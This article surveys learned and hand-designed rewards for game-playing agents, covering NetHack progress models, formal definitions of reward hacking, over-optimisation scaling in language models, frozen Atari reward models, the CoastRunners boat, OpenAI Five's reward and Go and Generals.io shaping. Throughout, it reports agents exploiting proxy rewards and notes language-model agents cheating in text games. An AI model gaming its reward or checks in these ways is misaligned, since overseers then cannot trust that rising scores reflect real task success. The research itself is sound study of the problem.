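A model that predicts elapsed time will use any clue to it, even one unrelated to playing well. NetHack can display a turn counter, and when Bruce and colleagues left it visible, their model relied on it almost exclusively. This greatly reduced the model's prediction error, the usual measure of its quality, but made it a much worse reward. The agent trained with it explored badly. It could earn the progress reward by doing anything, since even random moves advance the counter.

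Removing the counter solved the problem in NetHack, where the designer can blank out part of the screen. Other clues, such as daylight in Minecraft or a clock in the corner of a video, would be harder to remove.

The opposite problem arises when good play leaves the position unchanged. Bruce and colleagues mention balancing a pole, where success means that nothing happens. The mahjong leader who plays safe in the last round and a chess player holding a difficult draw are in a similar situation. A progress reward would give these players little or nothing for playing well, and might encourage them to take risks just to advance the game. None of the seven NetHack tasks tests this.

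The experiments did show a milder form of impatience. The trained agents gathered predicted progress faster than the experts or the intermediate human player, and Bruce and colleagues describe their behaviour as relatively reckless. The reward probably contributes to this recklessness. Suppose an expert spends 50 steps recovering from a fight and then takes 8 steps to reach the next level. The model learns that the screens before the recovery and after the descent are about 58 steps apart. An agent that skips the recovery may receive much of the reward for 58 steps after only 8.

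The tasks also encouraged haste. Five of them ended as soon as the agent reached its target, so its condition on arrival did not matter. In a full game of NetHack, the same haste could kill the character and end the game.

### Human habits and unfamiliar strategies

People do many things in a game that have little to do with winning it. The NetHack progress model responded to sensible signs of progress, such as dungeon level and armour, but also to the game's score, which Bruce and colleagues consider a poor measure of progress towards finishing the game. The score tends to rise as a game goes on, so it helps to predict elapsed time. An agent could in principle increase its score instead of making real progress. The experiments showed that the model was sensitive to the score, but not that this harmed the agent.

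AlphaStar's distance measures have a similar weakness in theory. Hamming distance counts every difference equally, so an agent loses as much reward for leaving out a building that did not affect the human's game as for leaving out the upgrade that won it. The win signal can correct this over many games, and the resemblance rewards were switched off most of the time, but Vinyals and colleagues did not test how much irrelevant imitation remained.

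A better strategy may also look unlike anything in the records. GAIfO handles this worst, because an agent that plays better than the experts is easy to distinguish from them and so loses reward. A progress reward penalises such strategies less. In the grid experiment, the agent's routes were far shorter than any demonstration but led in the same general direction. If the best route began by going the other way, perhaps to fetch a key that the recorded players never noticed, the progress reward would initially penalise it. The agent would have to discover the route's benefit through the task's own reward.

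Dreamer 4 has a stricter limit, because the agent can practise only what its world model can generate. In one test, Hafner and colleagues trained a world model without any recordings of the Nether, a lava-filled underworld that players can enter through a portal. The model generated poor video when it started from a Nether scene. They did not train an agent in that model, but an agent would have had to practise any strategy that depended on the Nether in a faulty copy of it, with a reward model that had not been trained on the real one.

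## How optimisation exploits the errors of a learned reward

A reward model will rate some positions too highly, whether it predicts who will win or how far play has progressed. An agent gets the same reward for reaching an overrated position as for reaching one that is correctly given the same rating. Training reinforces whatever brings the most reward, so errors that hardly matter in human games can come to dominate the agent's play.

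### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define the possibility of hacking by comparing pairs of policies. Let J_1(π) be the expected return of policy π under the proxy, and J_2(π) its expected return under the true reward. In a given environment, the two rewards are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π' such that

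J_1(π) < J_1(π') and J_2(π) > J_2(π')

An agent that switches from π to π' then raises its proxy reward but does worse at the real task.

Almost every proxy fails this test. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set contains all policies, two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. Suppose the best policy always wins and the model predicts 100% for it, while the worst always loses and the model predicts 0%. Another policy wins 60% of its games, but the model predicts 70%. An agent could also choose at random before each game, playing the best policy 65% of the time and the worst otherwise, which makes its real and predicted win rates both 65%. Switching from this mixture to the policy predicted to win 70% raises the predicted win rate by 5 points and lowers the real one by 5.

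The result holds even if the set contains only policies whose proxy reward is close to the maximum. However, an imperfect proxy can be safe when the agent can choose only from a limited list of policies. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning two of them never ranks a worse choice of rooms above a better one, but a reward for cleaning only the attic ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

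Potential-based shaping passes even the strict test, because it ranks policies as the win signal does. A prediction that replaces the win signal will usually fail. But failing means only that some change of policy would raise the predicted reward and do worse on the win signal, and Skalse and colleagues stress that training may never find such a change.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define hacking as something that a trained policy actually does. Their definition starts from a base policy, such as typical human behaviour. The proxy must have a positive correlation with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π, optimised for the proxy, does worse than the base policy under the true reward R:

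J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The base policy sets a threshold, so an agent that falls short of its predicted reward but still outperforms the base policy isn't hacking. For a game agent, a natural base is a policy that imitates the people in the records. Suppose that policy wins 50% of its games. An agent that is predicted to win 90% but wins 60% is not hacking, but it is if it wins only 40%. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

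Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use "over-optimisation" for training that keeps optimising a learned reward until doing so harms the true objective. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as a regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward.

An agent can exploit a proxy without over-optimising it in this sense. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), an agent trained on a hand-written proxy ended with a proxy reward of 23 and a true reward of 0. It had used a "cover" action twice and delivered none of the dirt. Its true reward stayed near zero throughout training, rather than rising and then falling.

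Two other problems can look like exploitation of a learned reward. The reward model can be wrong without any agent exploiting its errors, and an agent can play badly because it failed to learn. A designer can check for the second problem by using the learned reward to score the games of a player known to be good. If this player scores higher than the agent, the agent has not learned to maximise the reward. If the agent scores higher but wins less, the problem is in the reward.

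An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right during training. An agent can learn to run right instead of to get the coin.

### The argument in four steps

The case against using predicted winning as a reward goes as follows:

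1. A model of human games has errors.
2. The errors are larger in positions unlike those in the records.
3. Training moves the agent's play towards positions that the model overrates.
4. Predicted winning can therefore rise while real winning falls.

The argument concerns agents whose only reward is the prediction, or whose added reward changes which play is best. Each step of the argument is open to a serious objection.

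### Errors that more data does not remove

More data and larger networks reduce a model's errors, so the problem may fade with them, at least for a predictor with inputs as simple as Suphx's.

But more data makes a model better at predicting how often people win from a position, which can differ from the agent's own chance of winning. If people find a position's only winning move 40% of the time, even a perfect model of their results underestimates the chance of winning by 60 percentage points for an agent that always finds the move, and overestimates it by 40 points for one that never does.

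### Errors outside the records

A network can rate a position accurately without having seen it in training. For example, it can correctly favour a chess player who is two queens ahead in almost any arrangement of the other pieces. But it rates some unfamiliar positions badly, and a designer cannot find out which ones by testing it on human games.

Let d_H(s) be the share of recorded positions that are of kind s, d_A(s) the share in the agent's games, and e(s) the size of the model's error. The average error in the agent's games is

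Σ_s d_A(s) · e(s) = Σ_s d_H(s) · [d_A(s) / d_H(s)] · e(s)

The ratio in brackets is the weight that the agent's play gives to each error. Suppose the model is wrong by 80 points in one recorded position in 1,000 and by 1 point in all the others. Its average error on the records is about 1.1 points. If the agent learns to spend half its time in the badly rated positions, they are 500 times as common as in the records and the average error rises to about 40 points.

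Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that a learned reward with low test error can still give very poor results. They used three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on a person's arm. To get behaviour of varying quality, they made expert policies act at random some of the time. They used the true reward to label which of two recordings was better, and fitted a network to 52,326 of these comparisons. Finally, they trained one policy on the network's reward and another on the true reward.

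| Task | Network's accuracy on test comparisons | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the worse policy, so a failure to learn does not explain the poor results. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 under that reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 124. Under the true reward, they scored −27 and 129.

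Tien and colleagues attribute these failures to causal confusion, in which a model relies on something that accompanies success in its data but does not cause it. In most of the feeding data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of a smaller distance. That difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so moving the spoon towards the back of the person's head increased the learned reward. In the reaching data, fast joint movements were slightly correlated with high reward, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

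Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot. It did not help the feeding robot, because the network needed the misleading input, which was the spoon's position relative to the mouth. Networks with higher validation accuracy did not reliably produce better behaviour either, and some with 99.5% accuracy produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

The researchers also measured how far the learned rewards were from the true reward. Rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to it than rewards learned from clean labels on the kind of behaviour used to fit them, but further from it on the behaviour that arose when policies were trained on the learned rewards.

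These were robot tasks, with labels for pairs of recordings instead of game results. But a model trained on human results can have a similar flaw. For example, a Rocket League model can use the score as a sign of which team is stronger. This improves its predictions on human matches, so the usual accuracy test would favour keeping it.

### How training selects overrated play

A model may underrate as many plans outside the game records as it overrates. But the agent looks for the plans with the highest ratings rather than sampling them evenly.

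Suppose an agent can choose among 100 plans that each win 50% of the time, and a learned model estimates each plan's win rate. The model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The largest of 100 such errors is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so the highest-rated plan appears to win about 62.5% of the time but really wins 50%. The model is unbiased across all 100 plans, and the 12.5-point overestimate comes from choosing the plan with the highest rating.

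The average overrating grows slowly with the number of plans. It is about 8 points for the best-rated of 10 plans, 16 for the best-rated of 1,000 and 24 for the best-rated of a million.

Reinforcement learning repeatedly shifts the policy towards moves that bring more reward, which has a similar effect to listing plans and comparing them. The errors for similar policies are not independent, so an agent that tries a million slightly different policies may face far fewer than a million separate errors. If the model overrates every plan by the same 5 points, the error has no effect on the choice. But errors in positions far from those in the records may be much larger than 5 points.

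Training does not always lead an agent towards an outcome that its reward overvalues. In gin rummy, players collect matching cards and can either end a round early by "knocking" or wait for gin, a higher-scoring hand with no unmatched cards. In *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (2026), learning agents did not pursue gin even when the researchers rewarded it three times more. A hand-written expert program that knocked as soon as possible beat the trained agents in 70% to 99% of games and got gin in at most 1.7%.

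A likely explanation is that gin is too hard to get. If knocking earns 1 and succeeds 60% of the time, while waiting for gin earns 3 and succeeds 10% of the time, knocking still has twice the expected reward. An overrated position is similarly harmless if the agent can rarely reach it, or if the agent never discovers it because the path there leads through low-rated positions.

When the overrated states are easy to reach, the effect can be severe. Laidlaw and colleagues studied a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal was to minimise total commuting time, and the proxy was average speed. The two were correlated in ordinary traffic, but the agent learned to block the on-ramps, so cars on the motorway went fast while those on the ramps stopped completely. The agent's penalty under the true reward was about 25 times that of the base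 policy.

Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so ordinary traffic did not show that the correlation between the proxy and the true reward would fail there. In all five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, optimising the proxy without restraint led to a lower true reward than the base policy's. Most of the proxies were hand-written, and none came from records of human games.

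### Frozen reward models in Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) observed the effect in game agents in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents to play nine Atari games (Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Pong, Private Eye, Q*bert and Seaquest) without access to the score. Their reward came from a network that rated what was on the screen.

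To fit the network, the researchers used pairs of clips from the agent's play, each about 1.7 seconds long, with a label for the better clip. In most experiments a program chose the label from the hidden score, and a full training run used 6,800 labels. If the network's rewards for the two clips add up to R_1 and R_2, its predicted probability that the first is better is

exp(R_1) / (exp(R_1) + exp(R_2))

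The agents also started by imitating demonstrations from an expert game tester. In some runs, the researchers added automatic labels that ranked clips from the demonstrations above clips of the agent's early play.

Normally the researchers kept labelling new clips and refitting the reward model as the agent learned. To test for reward hacking, they froze the reward model from the most successful run in each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch for 50 million steps. A fully trained reward model should have made learning easier, but the new agent did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents whose reward model was updated during training. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

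The training curves for these three games show over-optimisation. The agent exploited errors in the frozen reward network, and its predicted reward rose dramatically while its real score collapsed. The paper plots only one run per game, so it does not show how much the timing or size of the collapse varies between runs.

In most games, the networks' rewards matched the real score reasonably well, especially when added up over 1,000 steps. The match was looser over 25 steps, the length of one clip. Ibarz and colleagues write that the looser match made the networks exploitable in games where an agent can profit from badly timed rewards.

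Human judges could introduce other loopholes. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent could sometimes benefit from missing the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted.

Ibarz and colleagues fitted their reward models to preferences and demonstrations, not to game results. They saw persistent hacking only with frozen reward models, although performance also dropped temporarily with updated ones. A model of human game results has different weaknesses, since its labels come from whole games instead of short clips. But if the designer fits it once to a fixed set of records, it is also frozen. When the agent discovers a new kind of position, nobody adds games that show how such positions turn out.

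The results also support a weaker version of the third step in the argument: training can lead an agent to overrated states, but it doesn't always do so. A standard learning algorithm found serious loopholes without special encouragement, but only three of the nine games had much worse results with a frozen model.

### When real results start to fall

Choosing an overrated plan does not by itself make an agent play worse. In the example with 100 plans, the chosen plan had a predicted win rate of 62.5% and won 50% of its games, but every other plan would also have won 50%. If the plans differ in quality, choosing the highest-rated one usually improves the result.

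Gao and colleagues give a formula for this case. Let X be the true value of a plan and Z an independent error, both normally distributed, with an average error of zero. If the model's rating is X + Z, the expected true value of a plan rated at x is

E[X] + (x − E[X]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Suppose plans' true win rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the prediction errors have the same standard deviation. On average, half of any apparent advantage is then real. The best-rated of 100 plans has a predicted win rate of about 68% and a real one of about 59%. The prediction is 9 points too high, but the agent still wins 9 points more often than with a random plan. Searching more plans would raise its real win rate further.

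Optimising the learned reward can lower the true win rate if the model's errors are much larger for some bad plans than for ordinary ones. Suppose 99% of plans are ordinary. Their true win rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the model rates them perfectly. The other 1% are strange plans that win 30% of the time. The model's ratings of these plans are also right on average, but the errors have a standard deviation of 20 points.

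| Number of plans compared | Predicted win rate of the chosen plan | Real win rate of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 63% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 33% |

An average set of 100 plans contains about one strange plan, which rarely gets the highest rating, so the agent usually chooses a good ordinary plan. An average set of 10,000 contains about 100 strange plans, and the most overrated of them usually gets the highest rating. Searching more plans therefore makes the agent choose a much worse one, even though the model does not overrate strange plans on average.

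A game agent could follow the same course. Early in training, it learns to keep its pieces safe and take undefended ones, which raises both its predicted and its actual chance of winning. Once it has used up these easy improvements, the highest remaining ratings are for unfamiliar positions that the model misjudges badly, such as one where the agent has blundered its queen and the model rates the loss as a sound sacrifice.

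### How the gap grew in language models

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its output the "gold" score. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preferences between pairs of answers. They optimised a language model against one of these smaller models and tracked its gold score.

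They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite, much as in the example with 100 plans. The other method was reinforcement learning. To measure how far each had moved from the starting policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero when two policies give every answer the same probability and grows as they diverge. With d as the square root of the KL, the gold score followed these curves closely:

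best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1).

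Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it held for up to 60,000. They link β mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. β fell steadily as the reward model got larger, so larger models could withstand more optimisation. They point out that independent normal errors alone could not have made the gold score fall, because it would then have kept rising with the proxy score.

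More data also gave better gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. The researchers did not find as clear a formula for the amount of data as for model size, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* also points out this gap.

Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found little sign that the larger one exploited the reward model faster. The gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both models, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL. Two sizes are limited evidence, and Gao and colleagues warn that far more capable systems might manipulate a reward deliberately, in ways their experiments could not capture.

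They also found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimisation. That seems to conflict with the robot experiments by Tien and colleagues, where validation accuracy was a poor guide, but the settings were very different. The small reward models had the same kind of architecture as the gold model and learned from answers by the language model that was about to be optimised. Tien and colleagues fitted networks to recordings of disturbed experts, then trained new policies that behaved very differently. An agent trained from scratch on a model of human games is closer to the second case.

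The formulas themselves are not a sound basis for predicting when a game agent will start to get worse. They describe single answers to written prompts, whereas one unusual move in a game can lead to a long series of positions that people never reach. Gao and colleagues list tests in other environments as future work.

### Evidence for models of human game results

A brief search found no published case of an agent over-optimising a model fitted to human game results. The closest are the Atari experiments, where some agents' predicted reward rose while their scores fell, but those reward models learned from preferences and demonstrations rather than game results. Suphx did learn from predicted human results, and it played better than the version trained on round scores.

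Suphx is not a strong test of the argument, because its predictor rates only the standing between rounds and so has few errors for an agent to exploit. A chess or Go model that rates every position would have many more. Evidence from several different settings supports the steps of the argument, but the full sequence is still a prediction for models of this kind.

Recent work on language-model agents does not fill this gap. However, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which used text games, found that most models hacked more often as tasks became harder. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the true reward levelled off or fell during training when models began to cheat.

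Over-optimisation would be fairly simple to test for directly, because the true result of a game is easy to observe. A researcher could train a model to predict wins from human chess games, freeze it, and then train an agent with only the model's predictions as its reward. At regular intervals, the agent would play a fixed set of opponents, and the researcher would compare the win rate the model predicted with the real one. If the predicted rate kept rising after the real rate had begun to fall, the agent would be over-optimising. If both rates stayed low, the agent would have failed to learn.

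## Learned rewards compared with hand-designed ones

A designer who does not trust a model of human results can write the reward by hand. According to Booth, Knox and colleagues, experts typically do this through trial and error. Agents exploit errors in hand-written rewards just as they exploit errors in learned ones, but the errors have different causes, and designers can find and correct them in different ways.

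### OpenAI Five's reward

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each try to destroy the main building in the other team's base. Berner and colleagues rewarded OpenAI Five for winning and attached rewards or penalties to 20 other things, including these:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 for every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 for every hero on the team |
| Destroying a defensive tower | 2.25 to 4.5 for every hero on the team |
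| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 for the hero |
| Dying | −1 for the hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 for the hero |
| Each second outside the assigned part of the map | −0.15 for the hero |

Killing an enemy carries a penalty of −0.6 because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, which earn rewards of their own. The penalty reduces the total reward for a kill, which would otherwise be too high.

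A hero also gains or loses reward as its health changes. With a fraction x of its full health, the hero's health counts as

(x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴) / 2

and the team multiplied this by 2. Falling from full to half health therefore costs about 0.56, while falling from half health to death costs about 1.44. The team set this formula once and never tuned it.

Berner and colleagues then subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so that one side's gain was always the other side's loss. They also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes of play, because heroes become much more powerful as the game goes on and late events would otherwise have dominated training. After 30 minutes, destroying a barracks earned about 1.3 instead of 6.

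The third adjustment shares rewards within the team. If a hero earns ρ_i and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄

where τ is a setting called team spirit. Suppose one hero earns 1 and its four teammates earn nothing. At τ = 0.5, that hero receives 0.6 and the others 0.1 each. The researchers ultimately wanted τ = 1, because only the team's success matters, but lower values gave each hero clearer feedback early in training.

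The team chose to reward events that Dota players generally agree are good. It modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but that method's guarantee does not apply because, for example, a hero earns reward for gaining gold and keeps that reward after spending or losing the gold. Before the adjustments, gaining 833 gold earns a hero as much reward as winning. Gold usually helps to win the game, so the two rewards mostly favour the same actions, but they may conflict in some positions.

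In a small-scale test on Dota 2, Berner and colleagues removed all the rewards except the one for winning. To their surprise, the agent still learned to beat a hand-coded bot consistently, though it needed much more training data. It seemed to play less effectively early in the game but had learned to coordinate fights later on, as one would expect when the reward arrives only at the end. However, beating a hand-coded bot is far easier than beating professionals.

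### The boat that went in circles

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example of a hand-written reward going wrong. In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the score comes from hitting targets along the route. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming that a high score would reflect good racing.

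The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average the agent scored 20% more than human players.

The game's designers wrote this reward for people, who want to finish the race anyway, so the score did not have to give them a reason to. A model of human results has a similar weakness when it rates queen sacrifices highly because strong players check them before playing them. Both rewards work only with something that people bring to the game and the agent lacks, which is the desire to finish in the first case and the checking in the second.

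OpenAI suggested remedies including human demonstrations, human feedback and a reward learned from many similar games. It also warned that a reward computed by a neural network could have "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no sensible goal. Replacing a faulty hand-designed reward with a learned one may therefore swap an obvious loophole for one that is harder to find.

The boat's loophole also depended on the form of the reward, because the agent kept every point it collected. If the main reward had been for winning the race, with the score used only as a potential, the agent would have lost all its points at the end, and circling would have earned nothing overall.

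### Winning by more in Go

The CoastRunners score has little to do with who finishes first. In Go the score decides the winner, so the margin of victory should be a much better proxy for winning. *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a 9×9 board instead of the usual 19×19.

Researchers modified Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, to predict the final difference in points and choose moves to maximise it. They compared it with SAI, a similar program trained on wins and losses. The score-based program stopped improving, and its training ended after 1.4 million self-play games. It was about 1,500 Elo points weaker than SAI after a comparable number of games. By the Elo formula, it would win about one game in 5,600 against SAI.

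An agent that maximises its expected margin will sometimes risk a certain win. Suppose a safe move is certain to win by half a point, while a riskier move has an even chance of winning by 20.5 points or losing by 10.5, for an average margin of 5 points. The agent chooses the riskier move, and its chance of winning falls from 100% to 50%.

A strong amateur won 14 of 15 games against the program. Several times, the amateur saw it try to increase its lead in a balanced position instead of settling for a narrow win, and lose as a result. It also failed to sacrifice a few stones for a better result.

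Pasqualini and colleagues did select for winning at one step. After each round of training, the new network replaced the old one only if it won at least 55% of 400 games between them. This was not enough to make up for the difference in what the networks learned to maximise.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the study compares only one training run of each kind, and the programs also differed in other ways, such as when they resigned. Predicting an exact score may also be harder than predicting a winner, which would mean that part of the gap comes from slower learning rather than the wrong goal. But the games against the amateur suggest that the goal mattered too. The final margin is easy to understand and contains no prediction error, yet it still ranks some moves differently from the chance of winning.

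A designer can include the score in the objective and still reward winning. Pasqualini and colleagues note that KataGo, for example, maximises a combination of its win rate and a nonlinear function of the score difference.

### Generals.io with and without shaping

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players expand across a grid and try to capture the opponent's base, called the general. Each player can see only their own cells and the cells next to them, but a scoreboard shows everyone's total land and army. Castles produce extra units, but capturing one uses up 40 to 50 units.

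Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, trained an agent to imitate strong human players and then improved it through self-play. They added potential-based shaping with a potential they had written by hand:

Φ = 0.3 Φ_land + 0.3 Φ_army + 0.4 Φ_castle

Each of the three parts is the logarithm of the agent's total divided by the opponent's, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Because of the logarithm, an army twice the size of the opponent's adds as much as an army half the size subtracts.

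The shaped agent won 71.9% of 2,000 games against an agent trained through self-play without shaping. The unshaped agent quickly settled on gathering an army and attacking, which experienced players could fend off. With shaping, the agent built up a material advantage and took fewer unnecessary risks. After further training against a pool of earlier versions, it ranked among the top 25 human players, but won only about 10% of its games against the top five.

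If the potential was zero at the end of each game, shaping did not change which policy was best. In that case, the 71.9% measures how much further the shaped agent had progressed when training stopped. Straka and Schmid do not say how they treated final positions, so their agent may also have had a lasting incentive to finish with more land.

A year later, an agent trained without any shaping did much better. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent that started from random play, used no human games and was rewarded only for the result. Over two months, it came first in all ten weekly rankings and won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games. It beat the two highest-rated people by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. It won 22 games against the 2025 agent and lost one, because of a connection failure.

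This does not show that shaping had held the older agent back, because the new agent also had a different network, a different training method and far more computing power. It trained for seven days on four graphics processors, while the older agent trained for 36 hours on one. Its simulator could run over 40 million turns per second on a single graphics processor, compared with about 3,500 for the old simulator on a 12-core computer.

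To isolate the effect of shaping, Straka and colleagues trained eight smaller agents on one processor each, four with shaping and four without. The potential this time was

Φ = 0.3 · clip(log(a/a′) / log 1.6) + 0.3 · clip(log(l/l′) / log 1.3)

where a and a′ are the two players' armies, l and l′ are their land, and clip limits each part to between −1 and 1. A 25% lead in army adds about 0.14. A 60% lead in army adds 0.3, as does a 30% lead in land, and larger leads add nothing more. The final potential was zero and γ was 1, so the theorem applied in full.

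On average, the shaped agents were behind the unshaped agents for about the first seven hours, then pulled ahead. After 24 hours they led by about 150 Elo points and won 75% of games against unshaped agents at the same stage. After 48 hours the lead had fallen to about 90 points, and they won 65% of games.

The researchers expect the gap to shrink further with more training, and their final agent had about 15 times as much experience as these small ones. But after 48 hours, the shaped and unshaped agents were practically level in two of the four pairs, while the shaped agent led by 152 and 219 points in the other two. The average lead therefore has a standard error of about 55 points. Shaping clearly helped early in training, but the experiment doesn't show how quickly the benefit disappears or whether it disappears in every run.

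These results suggest that the hand-written potential mainly made up for a shortage of games. The final agent had played about 40 billion turns by the time it faced people, or roughly 55 million games at about 730 turns each. That was enough to average out much of the noise in the win signal. A potential fitted to human results would probably also help most where games are slow or take a lot of compute to simulate.

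Even with that much training, the win signal was not enough on the full-size game. An agent that moves at random almost never captures a distant general, so it has almost no wins to learn from. The researchers therefore started the two generals 2 to 6 steps apart and increased the distance over five stages, until they were 17 to 28 steps apart. The agent moved to the next stage when it could win at least 60% of its games against a random opponent. This method still uses human knowledge of the game, but only to set the starting positions, so the reward for winning is unchanged.

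### Winning in self-play as a proxy

The win signal records the result of a game exactly, but the result depends on the opponent. Self-play training raises the agent's average win probability against current or earlier versions of itself, while the designer usually wants a high average against other opponents, such as people. A change of policy that raises the average in self-play can lower it against those other opponents, and vice versa.

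Rock-paper-scissors gives an extreme case. Suppose version 1 of an agent always plays rock. Version 2 learns to beat it by always playing paper, version 3 beats version 2 with scissors, and version 4 beats version 3 with rock. Each new version wins every game against the one before it, but version 4 is identical to version 1.

In theory, self-play can avoid this. If it reaches a Nash equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, no opponent can beat the resulting policy more than half the time on average, provided the players take each side equally often. But a real training run may stop far from equilibrium, as it did for the aggressive agent in Generals.io.

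Straka and Schmid's results from 2025 show how much the choice of opponent matters:

| Agent | Wins against the imitation agent | Wins against the unshaped self-play agent | Wins against the shaped agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without shaping | 68.8% | – | 28.1% |
| Self-play with shaping | 73.6% | 71.9% | – |
| The same, trained against a pool of earlier versions | 73.6% | 78.4% | 70.2% |

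The shaped agent had a large advantage over the unshaped agent, but shaping raised the win rate against the imitation agent by only 4.8 points. An agent then trained against a pool of opponents beat the shaped agent in 70.2% of games, but had the same win rate as the shaped agent against the imitation agent. The imitation agent copies human moves and is easy to exploit, so it is not a good substitute for strong players. Still, the results show that a large gain over related agents can bring little or no gain against a different opponent.

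The same caution applies to the 2026 shaping experiment. Its Elo ratings come only from games between different stages of the eight small agents, so the 150-point lead may not be as large against people.

OpenAI held public games against its Dota 2 agent partly to test whether creative opponents could exploit it consistently. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games in total, so at least one team won more than once.

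The final Generals.io agent did well against unfamiliar opponents, even though it had trained only against its current self. It won 69.6% of its games against people in the highest rating group. For these games, Straka and colleagues used a running average of the agent's weights over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. Once training was well under way, the averaged weights were on average 65 Elo points stronger than the latest ones. They suggest that averaging preserves skills against styles of play the agent no longer meets in self-play.

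A model trained on the results of human games reflects how games between people turn out, rather than games against the agent's training opponents. It is therefore more naturally suited to guiding an agent towards beating people than towards perfect play.

### Copying the winners in Coup

In Coup, players hold two hidden role cards and may lie about which roles they have. *CoupVisor* compares an agent that copies logged moves with one that learns through reinforcement learning, and its main finding is that the choice of reward decides which agent scores higher. When the reward was for short-term gains, the copying agent scored 1.04 per game and the reinforcement-learning agent scored −0.29. When the reward was for matching the moves of eventual winners, the reinforcement-learning agent scored 6.74 and the copying agent scored 3.38.

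This is weak evidence about winning, because the study scored agents on the reward and not on games won. The games were also recordings of scripted bots. At each turn, the program compared the agent's choice with the logged action and moved on to the next logged position, so the agent's choices never affected the coins gained or players eliminated.

The agent could therefore influence only one part of either reward, a bonus of 1 for choosing the logged action. In the short-term version, that action could come from any player, not just the eventual winner, which gives an advantage to an agent trained to copy all players.

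The study also trained the reinforcement-learning agent for 100 episodes with one reward and 1,000 with the other, so the difference in training length may explain part of the change. Matching recorded moves also did not ensure legal play. Coup's rules force a player with ten or more coins to take one particular action, but in the study's error analysis a trained agent chose a different action in 151 of 181 such positions.

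### The source of a reward and its form

In these experiments, the designers separately chose the source of the reward, such as a formula or a model fitted to games, and its form. The form determines whether the agent receives the level of some quantity at every step, only its increases, or both its increases and decreases, with anything left over subtracted at the end.

OpenAI Five's hand-written reward counted both gains and losses in a hero's health, but only gains in its gold. It also penalised the agent for every second that a hero spent in the wrong part of the map.

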